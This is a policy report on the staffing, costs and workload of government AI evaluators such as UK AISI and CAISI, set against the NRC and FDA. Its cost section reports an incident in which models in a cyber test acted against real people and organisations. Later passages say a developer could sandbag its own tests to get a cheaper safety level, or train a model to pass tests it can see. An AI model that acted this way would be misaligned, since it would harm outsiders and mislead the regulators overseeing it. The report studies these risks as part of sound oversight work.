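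| 2022 | 9.4% | 157 | 47 | 46 | 253 | 209 |
| 2023 | 7.4% | 117 | 31 | 47 | 198 | 280 |
| 2024 | 7.6% | 124 | 30 | 49 | 211 | 279 |
| 2025 | 12.4% | 179 | 127 | 22 | 335 | 105 |
| 2026 (projected) | 12.0% | 180 | 120 | 40 | 346 | 186 |

The NRC says the main cause was the Deferred Resignation Program, which let federal employees agree to leave at a later date, but its own count doesn't fit that explanation very well. Only 23 people left the NRC under the programme in fiscal 2025, while departures rose by 124. Another 90 left under it early in fiscal 2026. Even if all 23 who left under it in fiscal 2025 resigned rather than retired, the agency had 104 other resignations that year, more than three times the previous year's total.

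The projection for fiscal 2026 also seems to overestimate hiring. The NRC based it on departures up to 23 December 2025 and on historical averages, which gave 186 arrivals. Commissioner Crowell counted 59 hires in 16 months, which suggests that the actual number will be much lower.

The NRC says competition from private companies keeps its attrition high, and that it cannot match their pay "dollar-for-dollar". These companies offer higher maximum salaries, faster pay rises, and bonuses for finishing a project or running a plant well. The pay gap grows as employees gain experience and specialise, especially in skills that other employers can use. The agency therefore recruits well at entry level, spends heavily on training its recruits, and then loses them as their market value nears its peak.

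Government AI evaluators are easier for industry to hire away than nuclear inspectors, because developers can use their skills almost immediately. A nuclear inspector's knowledge of regulations and procedures is most valuable inside the NRC, while someone who is good at breaking a model's safeguards at UK AISI could do nearly the same job at Anthropic. Market value also peaks earlier in AI, so a government can't count on a decade of service after training a recruit. Xander Davies was 25 when The New York Times reported that he was leading UK AISI's red team.

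According to the earlier rows of the NRC's table, only 30 people resigned in fiscal 2024, about 1 per cent of the staff, although the industry paid more then too. Most NRC employees evidently accept the lower salary in normal times. The job itself changed in 2025, as the administration cut staff across the government and ordered a reorganisation of the agency. An AI evaluator that treated its staff well might keep more of them than the pay gap suggests, though nuclear engineers have never had offers like those in AI.

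The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC faster ways to appoint specialists and more freedom over their pay. By April 2026 the agency had not used the new hiring powers, so there is no evidence yet on whether they work. It said it hadn't needed them because it expected a reorganisation and greater efficiency, and that it had relied on older powers, such as retention bonuses, for the little hiring it did. It did plan to pay some performance awards under the act. The document that reports this also lists resident inspectors, senior risk engineers and senior executives among the agency's critical needs, and predicts that hiring will become harder over the next five years.

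### Why people take the lower salary

According to The New York Times, many UK AISI employees gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". In return, the institute advertises early access to several developers' unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to do research "without product pressure", and direct influence on government. New staff can also take charge of important problems early in their careers.

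Access to models is the hardest of these for a developer to match, since OpenAI is unlikely to let an Anthropic employee closely examine its next model. But developers grant that access voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, and that access resumed after 17 days. A longer interruption would make it harder for the institute to recruit staff as well as to test models.

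A public-safety mission gives governments less of an advantage in hiring because AI developers also offer one. Anthropic tells applicants for its red team that their work will make the world safer, inform policymakers and help to build defences against dangerous AI. An engineer who cares about these things can work on them there and earn a good salary. The government's better argument is independence, because a civil servant can criticise a model without harming their employer's sales.

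Independence attracts researchers only if someone hears their criticism. UK AISI offers its researchers opportunities to publish. CAISI did too until June 2026, when the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer adds that the centre played only a marginal part in that month's separate decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models, although its staff had apparently tested one of them days earlier. People who accept lower pay to influence policy may not stay long under those conditions. Transformer says CAISI still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, and a law making the centre permanent might help it attract more.

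Governments also rule out many candidates before discussing pay. The programme manager post at UK AISI requires a security clearance, and applicants for that clearance should normally have lived in Britain for the past five years. US agencies generally hire only citizens. Anthropic, by contrast, sponsors visas and keeps an immigration lawyer to help with them.

### Short stays and lost knowledge

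Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI should recruit talented people for tours of duty and that this would take more resources, FedScoop reports. Short terms make a low salary easier to accept, since two years at government pay costs a person much less than a career at it. They also bring in people who have recently worked with the newest models, which matters because skills in this field may be nearly worthless after five years.

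Short stays require constant hiring. If testers stay for two years on average, a team of 100 has to replace 50 people a year, an attrition rate four times the NRC's in its worst recent year. If each newcomer needs six months to become useful, the team loses a quarter of its capacity. With four-year stays, it would lose an eighth. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a body that relies on short tours needs more posts to do the same work.

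UK AISI has put part of its testing method into Inspect, its open-source program, so new engineers can rerun old tests after their predecessors leave. It is harder to pass on judgement, such as knowing when a low score means that the testers used the wrong tools. A body that classified models would also need someone who remembered why it had placed last year's model at a given level, especially if the developer appealed.

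Most of the known departures are of leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving, at a time when NIST staff feared layoffs, according to Fortune (2025). Collin Burns had been director for four days when the administration dismissed him in April 2026. Chris Fall resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, who had been head of NIST for three weeks, became acting director of CAISI as well, Axios reports. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

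UK AISI also changed leadership in September 2025, when Adam Beaumont joined from the intelligence agency GCHQ as interim director. Growth in the institute's headcount can't show how many researchers left, because new hires may have replaced them.

### Staff who come from developers or go to them

The people best able to test a frontier model have often helped to build one. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, led model alignment work at OpenAI. UK AISI also employs people from OpenAI and Google. Evaluators with this experience know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be, but they may also have friends, shares or a future job at the company whose model they are testing.

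US federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that could affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules generally keep new employees away from matters involving their former employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. In a team of 30, this restriction could remove the only specialist in a risk domain from every test of one developer's models.

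Former officials may not represent a company to the government on a specific matter they worked on, but they can usually work for it. Kelly joined Anthropic later in 2025. In Britain, civil servants must declare shareholdings that their official position could benefit. For up to two years after they leave, they may need approval for a new job, and the department can require a waiting period or ban them from lobbying.

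These rules do less to address the knowledge that testers take to a new job. Someone who has spent two years examining unreleased models from several companies has learned things about each company that the others would like to know. A confidentiality agreement can forbid the tester to share this information, but the tester will still remember which methods worked. Developers may become more reluctant to share models if they expect testers to join a competitor.

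The prospect of a job at a developer could make a tester lenient, but it could also encourage the tester to find impressive faults, since those best demonstrate a red-teamer's skill. The risk of leniency is probably greater among officials who make binding decisions, because a company gains directly from a favourable ruling. UK AISI's present staff only advise, so they have less to offer a developer.

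Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would be simple, but it would leave governments with fewer qualified candidates. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company. A general concern about conflicts of interest would also have applied to Christiano, although a director has more power over what the centre tests and reports. Whatever the reason, other researchers who have worked at Anthropic have now seen that they could accept a government job and then be removed from it.

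Owning shares is the easiest conflict of interest to define and one of the most expensive to remove. The NRC and the FDA go beyond the general federal rules and forbid many of their staff to own shares in companies the agencies regulate. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, a choice he called "expensive" but right. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion. That would be a 225-fold increase, though an early stake would have grown less because the company has issued new shares since.

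An AI regulator that copied the older agencies' rule would require engineers to sell shares that had made up much of their past pay. They might have to wait to sell, because private companies often control when employees can sell their shares. When the US government requires officials to sell, it can let them postpone the capital gains tax, but it doesn't compensate them if the price later rises.

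## How much computing power do evaluations need, and who pays for it?

Testing one frontier model's hacking ability costs roughly $26,000 to $79,000 in model use at 2026 prices, less than a quarter of what one employee costs in a year. Computing is therefore still a smaller expense than staff for a government evaluator. That could change quickly because newer models need longer tests. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI appears to disclose whether it pays developers for this use or gets it free.

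### Where the cost comes from

Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than a word. The cost of an evaluation is:

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token + infrastructure + labour

Repeating a test raises its cost and can change the result. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service test on which a model scored 60 per cent in single runs but 25 per cent when it had to succeed in all eight of eight attempts. The survey also reports that a research project spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks. Running every test eight times would have cost about $320,000.

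The number of tokens depends on the length of the task and the software that connects the model to its tools. In one comparison in the survey, the cost of identical tasks differed 33-fold depending on how the researchers had set up the model.

Infrastructure includes the computers that the model works on or attacks. The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, has around 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Running ten attempts at once would take ten copies, or about 200 machines. Staff also have to monitor the machines. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems in July 2026 and found that models in a routine cyber test had acted against real people and organisations.

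The labour in an evaluation includes reading transcripts and measuring how well people do on the same tasks. For RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. The total could be as high as 568 hours, which is more than a quarter of a staff-year, though later tests can reuse the results. Software can replace some human grading, but it also costs money. PaperBench, which asks a model to reproduce 20 research papers, cost about $8,000 to run. Grading with a small model added about $1,300, and a larger one would have added about $16,600, roughly twice the cost of running the test.

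### The cost of one cyber evaluation

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AISI tests that use 71 hacking puzzles, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. That makes 355 attempts and up to 17.75 billion tokens in total.

The price per token is harder to estimate because most of what a model reads during a long task is text it has already processed, for which developers charge much less. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites UK AISI's figure of about $80 for a 100-million-token run by Anthropic's Opus 4.6, or 80 cents per million tokens. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, which suggests about $4 per million.

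UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 per attempt and a maximum below $60. Each attempt had a limit of 50 million tokens, and many ended before reaching it. At five times the price per token, the average would be about $50.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, average use | 71 tasks × 5 attempts × $50 | $17,750 |
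| Hacking puzzles, if every attempt reached the limit | 71 tasks × 5 attempts × 50m tokens × $4 per million | $71,000 |
| Two simulated networks | 2 networks × 10 attempts × 100m tokens × $4 per million | $8,000 |
| Machines for the networks | 2 × 10 attempts × 20 machines × 10 hours × $0.20 (assumed) | $800 |
| Staff | 2 people for a month (assumed), at $350,000 a year each | $58,000 |

The total is about $85,000 with average use and $138,000 if every puzzle attempt reached its limit. Staff make up 42 to 69 per cent of the total, even though the example leaves out the cost of writing the tests. The prices date from spring 2026, but a more recent budget gives a similar result. In September, Epoch AI allowed $300 for each attempt at a mathematics problem, so 355 attempts would cost at most $106,500.

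### UK AISI's July 2026 briefing

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published on 3 July 2026, warns that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", citing evidence that a model's measured ability depends heavily on how many tokens testers let it use. The briefing gives no prices.

The researchers let models work up to a high token limit and recorded how many tokens each had used when it first succeeded. They could then calculate the score under any lower limit without running the models again. When a model's working memory filled up, software replaced the older material with a summary so the model could continue. The technical paper covers seven benchmarks, with limits from 5 million tokens for academic questions to 100 million for The Last Ones.

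The largest effects were on cyber tasks. UK AISI measures how well a model does on these tasks with an 80 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes four times out of five.

| Measure | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the frontier | About 2 hours (2.5m tokens) | About 14 hours (50m tokens) |
| Horizon of one recent model | About 40 minutes (2.5m tokens) | About 4 hours (50m tokens) |
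| Time for the frontier horizon to double | 67 to 91 days (2.5m tokens) | 40 to 50 days (50m tokens) |
| Completing The Last Ones | No model (under 30m tokens) | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts (up to 100m tokens) |

The doubling times come from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

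The token budget can change a model's safety classification. If a safety level began at a horizon of ten hours, the best models would fall below it with 2.5 million tokens and above it with 50 million. A standard would have to specify the token budget as well as the score, or a developer and a regulator could both run the same test honestly and assign the model different levels.

According to the briefing, performance on software engineering rose by about 25 per cent when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But published tests already use up to about 7 million tokens on one of the two benchmarks and 16 million on the other. In the technical paper, McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond those budgets added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens.

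Cyber tasks are different because a model can check whether an attack worked and try again. In UK AISI's cyber tests, the software also notified the model when it had succeeded. Attackers usually know when they have broken in, so this help is more realistic in cyber tests than it would be in many other fields.

All ten models were still improving on the hacking puzzles when they reached 50 million tokens, so even those scores may be too low. UK AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens stop helping models solve harder tasks, but it has not yet found one for hacking. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless attempts. The low point shows roughly what a cost-conscious attacker would spend, though a government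 planning an attack might spend much more.

Success rates in the March study rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would therefore cost as much as the first 50 million, but would raise the success rate only about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million did. This is the best support for UK AISI's warning. A single attempt costs little, but gaining the last few percentage points requires many attempts at very large budgets.

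### Falling prices and longer tasks

A given level of performance gets cheaper every year, but the newest models are getting more expensive to test. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18. The newer models were larger and wrote far more text before answering.

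Evaluators mostly face rising costs because their job is to test the newest models. The size of the increase is uncertain because the frontier trend seems to be based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The benchmarks also leave out the longest tasks, where costs may be rising even faster.

UK AISI finds that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in proportion to the time a human would take to do it. In its earlier estimate, the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, or grew about sixfold in a year. A five- to tenfold annual fall in token prices would roughly offset that growth, but would fall far short at the faster rates in the table.

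Tasks that take people weeks could be very expensive to use as tests. The briefing mentions a model that used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild an existing program. At $4 per million tokens, one attempt of that length would cost $4,000, and five attempts at each of 71 such tasks would cost $1.4 million. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) allows a tenth as many tokens per task, 100 million, and still covers only fourteen problems because of its computing budget.

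Much of the money spent on an evaluation can go to failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of mathematical ability made up of 68 unsolved problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in its official run, which cost roughly $20,000. Four other models solved none.

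Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. The successful ones cost less than $6,000 of that, but nobody could have known in advance which ones would succeed. Every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300, so Astra probably would not have solved any of them under the official limit.

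Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calculates those amounts at the developers' standard prices, so they may differ from what Epoch AI paid. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of those solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so the extra solutions may reflect a better model as well as a bigger budget.

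Falling prices may also soon let many more attackers afford an ability that only rich ones can afford today. If the price of Astra's $1,384 solution fell tenfold in a year, it would cost about $140. A regulator that tested only at today's ordinary budgets would repeatedly have to raise the levels of models already on sale.

Evaluators can save money by stopping tests early. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that ends a test once further attempts would barely change the estimate. It cut planned attempts by 57 to 97 per cent, though these were public tests of skills such as mathematics, science and writing. The accompanying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, gives a typical case of 200 questions with ten attempts each. A cyber evaluation with five attempts per task has fewer attempts to cut. The program is also designed to be cautious about stopping when successes are rare, which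 is when a single success may reveal a dangerous ability.

### Hosted models, open models and research

Most tests of the leading American models run on the developer's own computers, so the evaluator needs access and money or credits, but few chips of its own. UK AISI has agreements with the main developers, and Anthropic gave it versions of Mythos Preview to test. AISI also reports that it has a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have committed to work with it under memoranda with the government. CAISI has voluntary agreements with five developers. None of these descriptions covers who pays for the tokens used in testing.

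Evaluators can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own hardware. The developer then can't see the tests, limit the number of attempts or withdraw the model. AISI has tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found them four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

Britain's AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. That is the value of a national programme with many other users, and the institute doesn't publish its share. The programme includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,444 specialised AI chips, according to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), a government call for research proposals.

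CAISI has nothing comparable in its own budget. IFP's formula would put about $1.0 million of CAISI's $15 million for fiscal 2026 toward computing. At the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face uses for one such chip, that would rent about 46 chips all year, less than 1% of the number in Isambard-AI. The Energy Department owns some of the world's largest supercomputers and belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce, but CAISI doesn't appear to publish how much time it gets on them, if any.

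Evaluators need the most hardware of their own for research, which often involves training or retraining models. An evaluator might retrain an open-weight model to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Some tests of whether AI can do AI research also involve training. MLE-Bench, for example, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions. The model gets a chip for 24 hours on each, so a single pass takes 1,800 chip-hours.

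The department that oversees UK AISI also pays for the national programme, and it has offered start-ups up to 1 million hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. At Hugging Face's rate, 1 million hours would be worth $2.5 million. If UK AISI receives similar amounts of computing time, its budget of £66 million a year understates what Britain spends on it.

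### What free credits could do to independence

A developer that supplies free credits can influence an evaluation's result by limiting them. If it offered only enough credits for 2.5 million tokens per task, a model with a 14-hour horizon might appear to have a two-hour one. The developer could do this without lying or hiding anything, and the evaluator might not realise how much it had missed.

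An evaluator that paid for its own computing would still depend on the developer in other ways. It would need the developer's permission to test a model before release and to switch off the model's safety filters, access that ordinary customers can't buy. The tests would also still run on the developer's computers, where the company could in principle read them and train its next model to pass.

Epoch AI's arrangement with OpenAI shows how money from a developer can damage trust. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, an earlier mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI could publish results for any model but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. Some of the mathematicians who contributed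 problems raised concerns, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it hadn't explained the relationship clearly enough. The arrangement gave outsiders less reason to trust the scores, though it doesn't show that any of them were wrong.

There is a reasonable case for giving evaluators free use of a developer's models. Serving extra tokens probably costs a developer less than it charges, and taxpayers may object to paying a company so that the government can check its product. Drug companies pay for the trials that the FDA reviews. But developers can refuse to supply tokens under the present voluntary agreements, so free use would be much safer if the evaluator set the number of tokens and the developer had to supply them.

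### Is 8 per cent enough?

IFP puts the budget for a fully equipped CAISI at $84 million. If IFP calculated both the 8 per cent for computing and the 10 per cent for contracts as shares of staff and overhead costs, the total includes about $71.2 million for staff and overheads and $5.7 million for computing.

The computing allowance is about right for running a standard set of tests on hosted models in 2026. If testing each release in each of five risk domains took as many tokens as the cyber example, testing would cost $2.6 million to $7.9 million a year for twenty releases and $4.2 million to $13.0 million for 33. Some domains should cost less, because models seem to gain little from long attempts at medical questions and perhaps at some biology tests.

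The $5.7 million allowance leaves little for elicitation, since running the full tests with three different set-ups would cost $7.7 million to $23.7 million. If spent entirely on renting hardware, the allowance would pay for about 260 chips for a year, equivalent to 5 per cent of Isambard-AI, with nothing left for hosted models.

It could also be out of date within a year. At the lowest growth rate Gundlach and colleagues found, threefold a year, even the $2.6 million estimate would reach $7.7 million the following year. An evaluator could avoid this increase by keeping its token limits fixed, but it would then miss more of what newer models can do. Since the number of tokens a model needs depends little on staff numbers, it would make more sense to budget for computing by release and domain, with a reserve for unusually capable models.

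IFP's formula implies $1.0 million for CAISI as it was in fiscal 2026. If developers charged full price, that would pay for 13 to 39 evaluations like the cyber example.

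## How large would a body that classifies frontier models have to be?

A body that tested twenty frontier models a year and gave each one a safety level would need about 150 technical staff and 20 support staff, and would cost roughly $60 million a year before computing and contracts. The estimate rises to about 260 people and $92 million if it allows for busy months, modified models and the lawyers needed for binding decisions. Several of the inputs are guesses, and plausible changes to two of them could put the number of technical staff anywhere from 85 to 287.

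### Published estimates

The most detailed published estimate comes from a May 2026 study by IFP. It lists the tasks that CAISI received from Commerce Secretary Lutnick and from the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, and estimates the staff, computing and other spending each would require. IFP also spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at UK AISI and similar bodies.

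IFP prices two versions of the centre. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but it would have little time for industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million and could carry out all its tasks, running more tests more often. At IFP's full rate of about $454,000 per employee, the limited version would have 57 people and the equipped one 185.

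The equipped version has four workstreams. The last column shows how many technical posts each could fund if all its money went on staff, using IFP's cost of $350,000 per post before overheads.

| Workstream | Annual cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
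| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total | $52.0m | 149 |

Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing make up the rest of the $84 million. IFP's own ratios give a total of only about $79 million, even with one support worker for every six technical staff, but the $5 million gap doesn't matter much in an estimate this rough.

In IFP's study, building and running evaluations, the part that overlaps with classification, comes to $38.3 million, or about 109 people. Much of the study's total would pay for things a classifying body could leave out, such as hackathons and a national clearing house for reports of AI-enabled attacks. The Action Plan only recommends what agencies should do, so IFP doesn't estimate the cost of binding classification, and its figures don't cover inspectors, appeals or the legal work of defending a decision.

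IFP's figure of $850 million, for matching Britain's share of government spending, has even less to do with workload.

Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate is close to $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment in June 2026 to raise CAISI's funding to that level, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer reports instead that such amendments were never formally introduced, because a procedural rule bars a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million. Neither account mentions a calculation behind the $100 million. That amount would pay for about 220 people at IFP's full rate.

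The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the broader bill that Obernolte drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, includes the same annual sum. CAISI would use part of the money to license private auditors. Obernolte's narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would authorise $20 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Ted Lieu, would authorise $10 million for fiscal 2027.

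All three bills would bar governments from using what a company shares with the centre to regulate that company's activities. The two smaller bills also deny the centre any regulatory authority. Congress could therefore pass any of the three and fund it in full, and there would still be no body that could assign safety levels based on its own tests.

### An estimate from the workload

Another approach is to add up the work. The number of technical staff is:

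(releases × risk domains × person-weeks per domain + developers × inspection weeks) ÷ working weeks a year + staff who build tests

A person-week is one person's work for one week. All the inputs below are assumptions.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Major releases a year | 20 |
| Risk domains tested for each release | 4 |
| Person-weeks per domain | 30 |
| Developers | 8 |
| Inspection weeks per developer | 100 |
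| Working weeks a year | 44 |
| Staff who build tests | 80 |

Testing takes 20 × 4 × 30 = 2,400 person-weeks a year, and inspection takes 8 × 100 = 800. If each person works 44 weeks a year, the total of 3,200 requires about 73 people. Adding 80 test builders makes 153 technical staff, and one support post for every eight of them brings the body to 172 people. At $350,000 each, they cost $60 million. Adding overheads, contracts and computing at IFP's percentages would raise that to $78 million.

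Two people could probably run a standard set of hacking tests in a month, which is about nine of the thirty person-weeks per domain. The team would need the rest to try several set-ups to find the model's full ability, test the safeguards, read the unusual transcripts, answer the developer's objections and write a decision that could survive an appeal.

CAISI's record provides a rough check. It completed about 40 evaluations in about its first two years of testing. If it had 19 to 30 technical staff throughout and they did nothing else, each evaluation took 42 to 66 person-weeks. If they spent half their time on evaluations, each took 21 to 33. Some evaluations may have covered several domains and others only one question, so this check supports 30 person-weeks only as an order of magnitude.

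Evaluating a model in four domains, at 30 person-weeks each, would take 2.7 staff-years per release. This is also close to the FDA's average of about 2.5 staff-years of reviewer time for each new-drug application. FDA reviewers do not repeat the company's trials, but they have far more documents to read than model evaluators do.

The 100 inspection weeks equal a little over two people per developer, about the same as the NRC's two resident inspectors at a typical nuclear site. The AI inspectors would check that the developer had installed the safeguards its level required, and that the model on sale was the one the agency had tested. The NRC needs many more people to support its resident inspectors, and its whole oversight programme has about five FTE per reactor. At five per developer, the AI body would need 22 more technical staff.

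The number of test builders has the weakest support, although it accounts for more than half of the total. The estimate of 80 assumes 20 for each domain. IFP's budget for developing evaluations and standards would pay for about 70 people, and the NRC has 99 FTE for research on operating reactors. Both figures are in the same range as the estimate, but neither covers quite the same work.

### The two inputs that matter most

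Doubling the number of test builders adds 80 people, doubling the person-weeks per domain adds 55, and doubling the inspection time adds 18. The table shows the technical staff required as the two inputs with the largest effects change.

| Person-weeks per domain | 40 test builders | 80 test builders | 160 test builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85 | 125 | 205 |
| 30 | 113 | 153 | 233 |
| 60 | 167 | 207 | 287 |

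With support staff, the cost is $34 million to $113 million before computing and contracts. IFP expects the number of builders to fall after the first few years, but that seems optimistic because models become too capable for their tests so quickly.

The formula multiplies the number of releases by the number of person-weeks, so doubling either has the same effect. With 33 releases a year instead of 20, the body would need 188 technical staff. The number of releases it had to classify would depend largely on how the law defined a frontier model. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act counts any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a fixed threshold that more models will cross each year. The AI Security and Innovation Act would instead have the centre's director define covered systems by their capabilities and requirements within 180 days, then update the definition.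 An agency that wrote its own definition could keep its workload within its budget, but it might be tempted to exclude models it had no time to test.

Staffing for an average year would also leave the agency short of testers in busy months. Under a 30-day deadline like the one in the American AI Security Act, the 120 person-weeks of testing for one model would take 28 people working full time. The formula provides about 55 testers, enough for two models at once. If twenty releases fell at random through the year, three or more would arrive in the same month almost three times a year. Testing three at once would take 84 people, about 30 more than the formula provides. Developers often release models close together to compete with one another, which would make the peaks worse. The agency could borrow test builders for a month, but then it would fall behind on new tests.

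Changes to models after release would add work. The Obernolte and Trahan draft counts a new fine-tuning option, the release of a model's weights or a new feature as a substantial modification if it calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. If each of the twenty models had two such changes a year and each retest took a quarter of the original effort, the body would need another 27 people. That estimate could be low, since the FDA receives nearly 24 requests to change approved drugs for every new application.

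Together, busy months and modifications raise the technical staff from 153 to about 210. A body that makes binding decisions also needs more lawyers and administrators than a research institute. The NRC has about one corporate support post for every four other staff. At that ratio, the AI body would have about 260 people and cost $92 million before computing and contracts. That figure is a better estimate than the $60 million of what a legislature should expect to fund, though it depends on two more assumptions.

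### What the regulators' ratios imply

The NRC has 18.4 FTE for each operating reactor, including corporate support. An AI body with the same number for each of eight developers would have 147 people and cost about $51 million. The FDA has 43 FTE for each new-drug application. An AI body with that many for each of twenty model releases would have about 860 people and a budget of $295 million.

| Basis of the estimate | Total staff | Annual cost |
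|---|---|---|
| IFP, limited CAISI | 57 | $26m |
| NRC ratio, per developer | 147 | $51m |
| Workload formula | 172 | $60m, before computing and contracts |
| IFP, equipped CAISI | 185 | $84m |
| Obernolte | About 220 | About $100m |
| Workload formula with busy months, modifications and more support | About 260 | $92m, before computing and contracts |
| FDA ratio, per release | About 860 | $295m |

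The FDA's ratio gives almost six times as many people as the NRC's, mostly because the NRC's ratio is per reactor. A developer is more like a company that runs reactors, since it has several products. Between 20 and 30 companies run America's reactors, so the NRC has 58 to 87 staff per company. At that rate, a regulator of eight developers would need 466 to 699 staff, which closes most of the gap. The per-reactor estimate is close to the workload formula's only because it counts each developer, such as OpenAI, as one reactor.

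The FDA's ratio also includes its work on drugs in trials and on sale. A new AI body would start with few models to watch, and the number might stay small because developers withdraw old models after a year or two. But nobody can recall open-weight models, so the body would have to reconsider their levels for as long as people used them.

Estimates based only on the staff time spent on each application are smaller, but they still differ. Twenty releases would take about 50 people at the FDA's average of 2.5 staff-years each, and 210 at the 10.5 staff-years implied by an 18-month NRC review of a construction permit. The workload formula's estimate of 55 testers is at the low end of this range. To give AI models the scrutiny of a new reactor, a legislature would have to pay for about four times as many testers and accept reviews that last longer than most models stay at the frontier.

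### Who should run the tests?

The estimates so far assume that the government runs every test. It could instead review evidence that developers produce, or supervise private auditors. The table applies the same formula to all three designs, using illustrative inputs.

| Design | Person-weeks per domain | Inspection weeks per developer | Test builders | Technical staff | Total staff | Cost before computing and contracts |
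|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government runs the tests | 30 | 100 | 80 | 153 | 172 | $60m |
| Government reviews the developer's evidence | 10 | 200 | 40 | 95 | 106 | $37m |
| Private auditors test under supervision | 5 | 100 | 40 | 67 | 76 | $26m |

The government gets the best evidence by running the tests itself, because its own staff choose the tools, the prompts and the token budget. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration similarly crashes cars into walls, which ABC News contrasts with the voluntary system for AI. But American carmakers certify their own cars, and the agency's crash tests serve as checks. A car also behaves much the same way in every crash, so one test provides a lot of information.

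Under the review design, developers would run the tests and the government would check their work, as the FDA does. This takes fewer people to build tests but more inspection, because someone has to verify that developers ran the tests they reported. The saving could be smaller than the table suggests. If reviewing each release took as long as reviewing the average FDA application, the body would need about 126 technical staff instead of 95.

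A developer also has a reason not to try very hard to get a high score, since a low one could put its model at a lower safety level with cheaper safeguards. The agency would therefore have to prescribe the test method in detail and repeat a sample of the tests without warning. To do either, it would need staff who know how to test models themselves.

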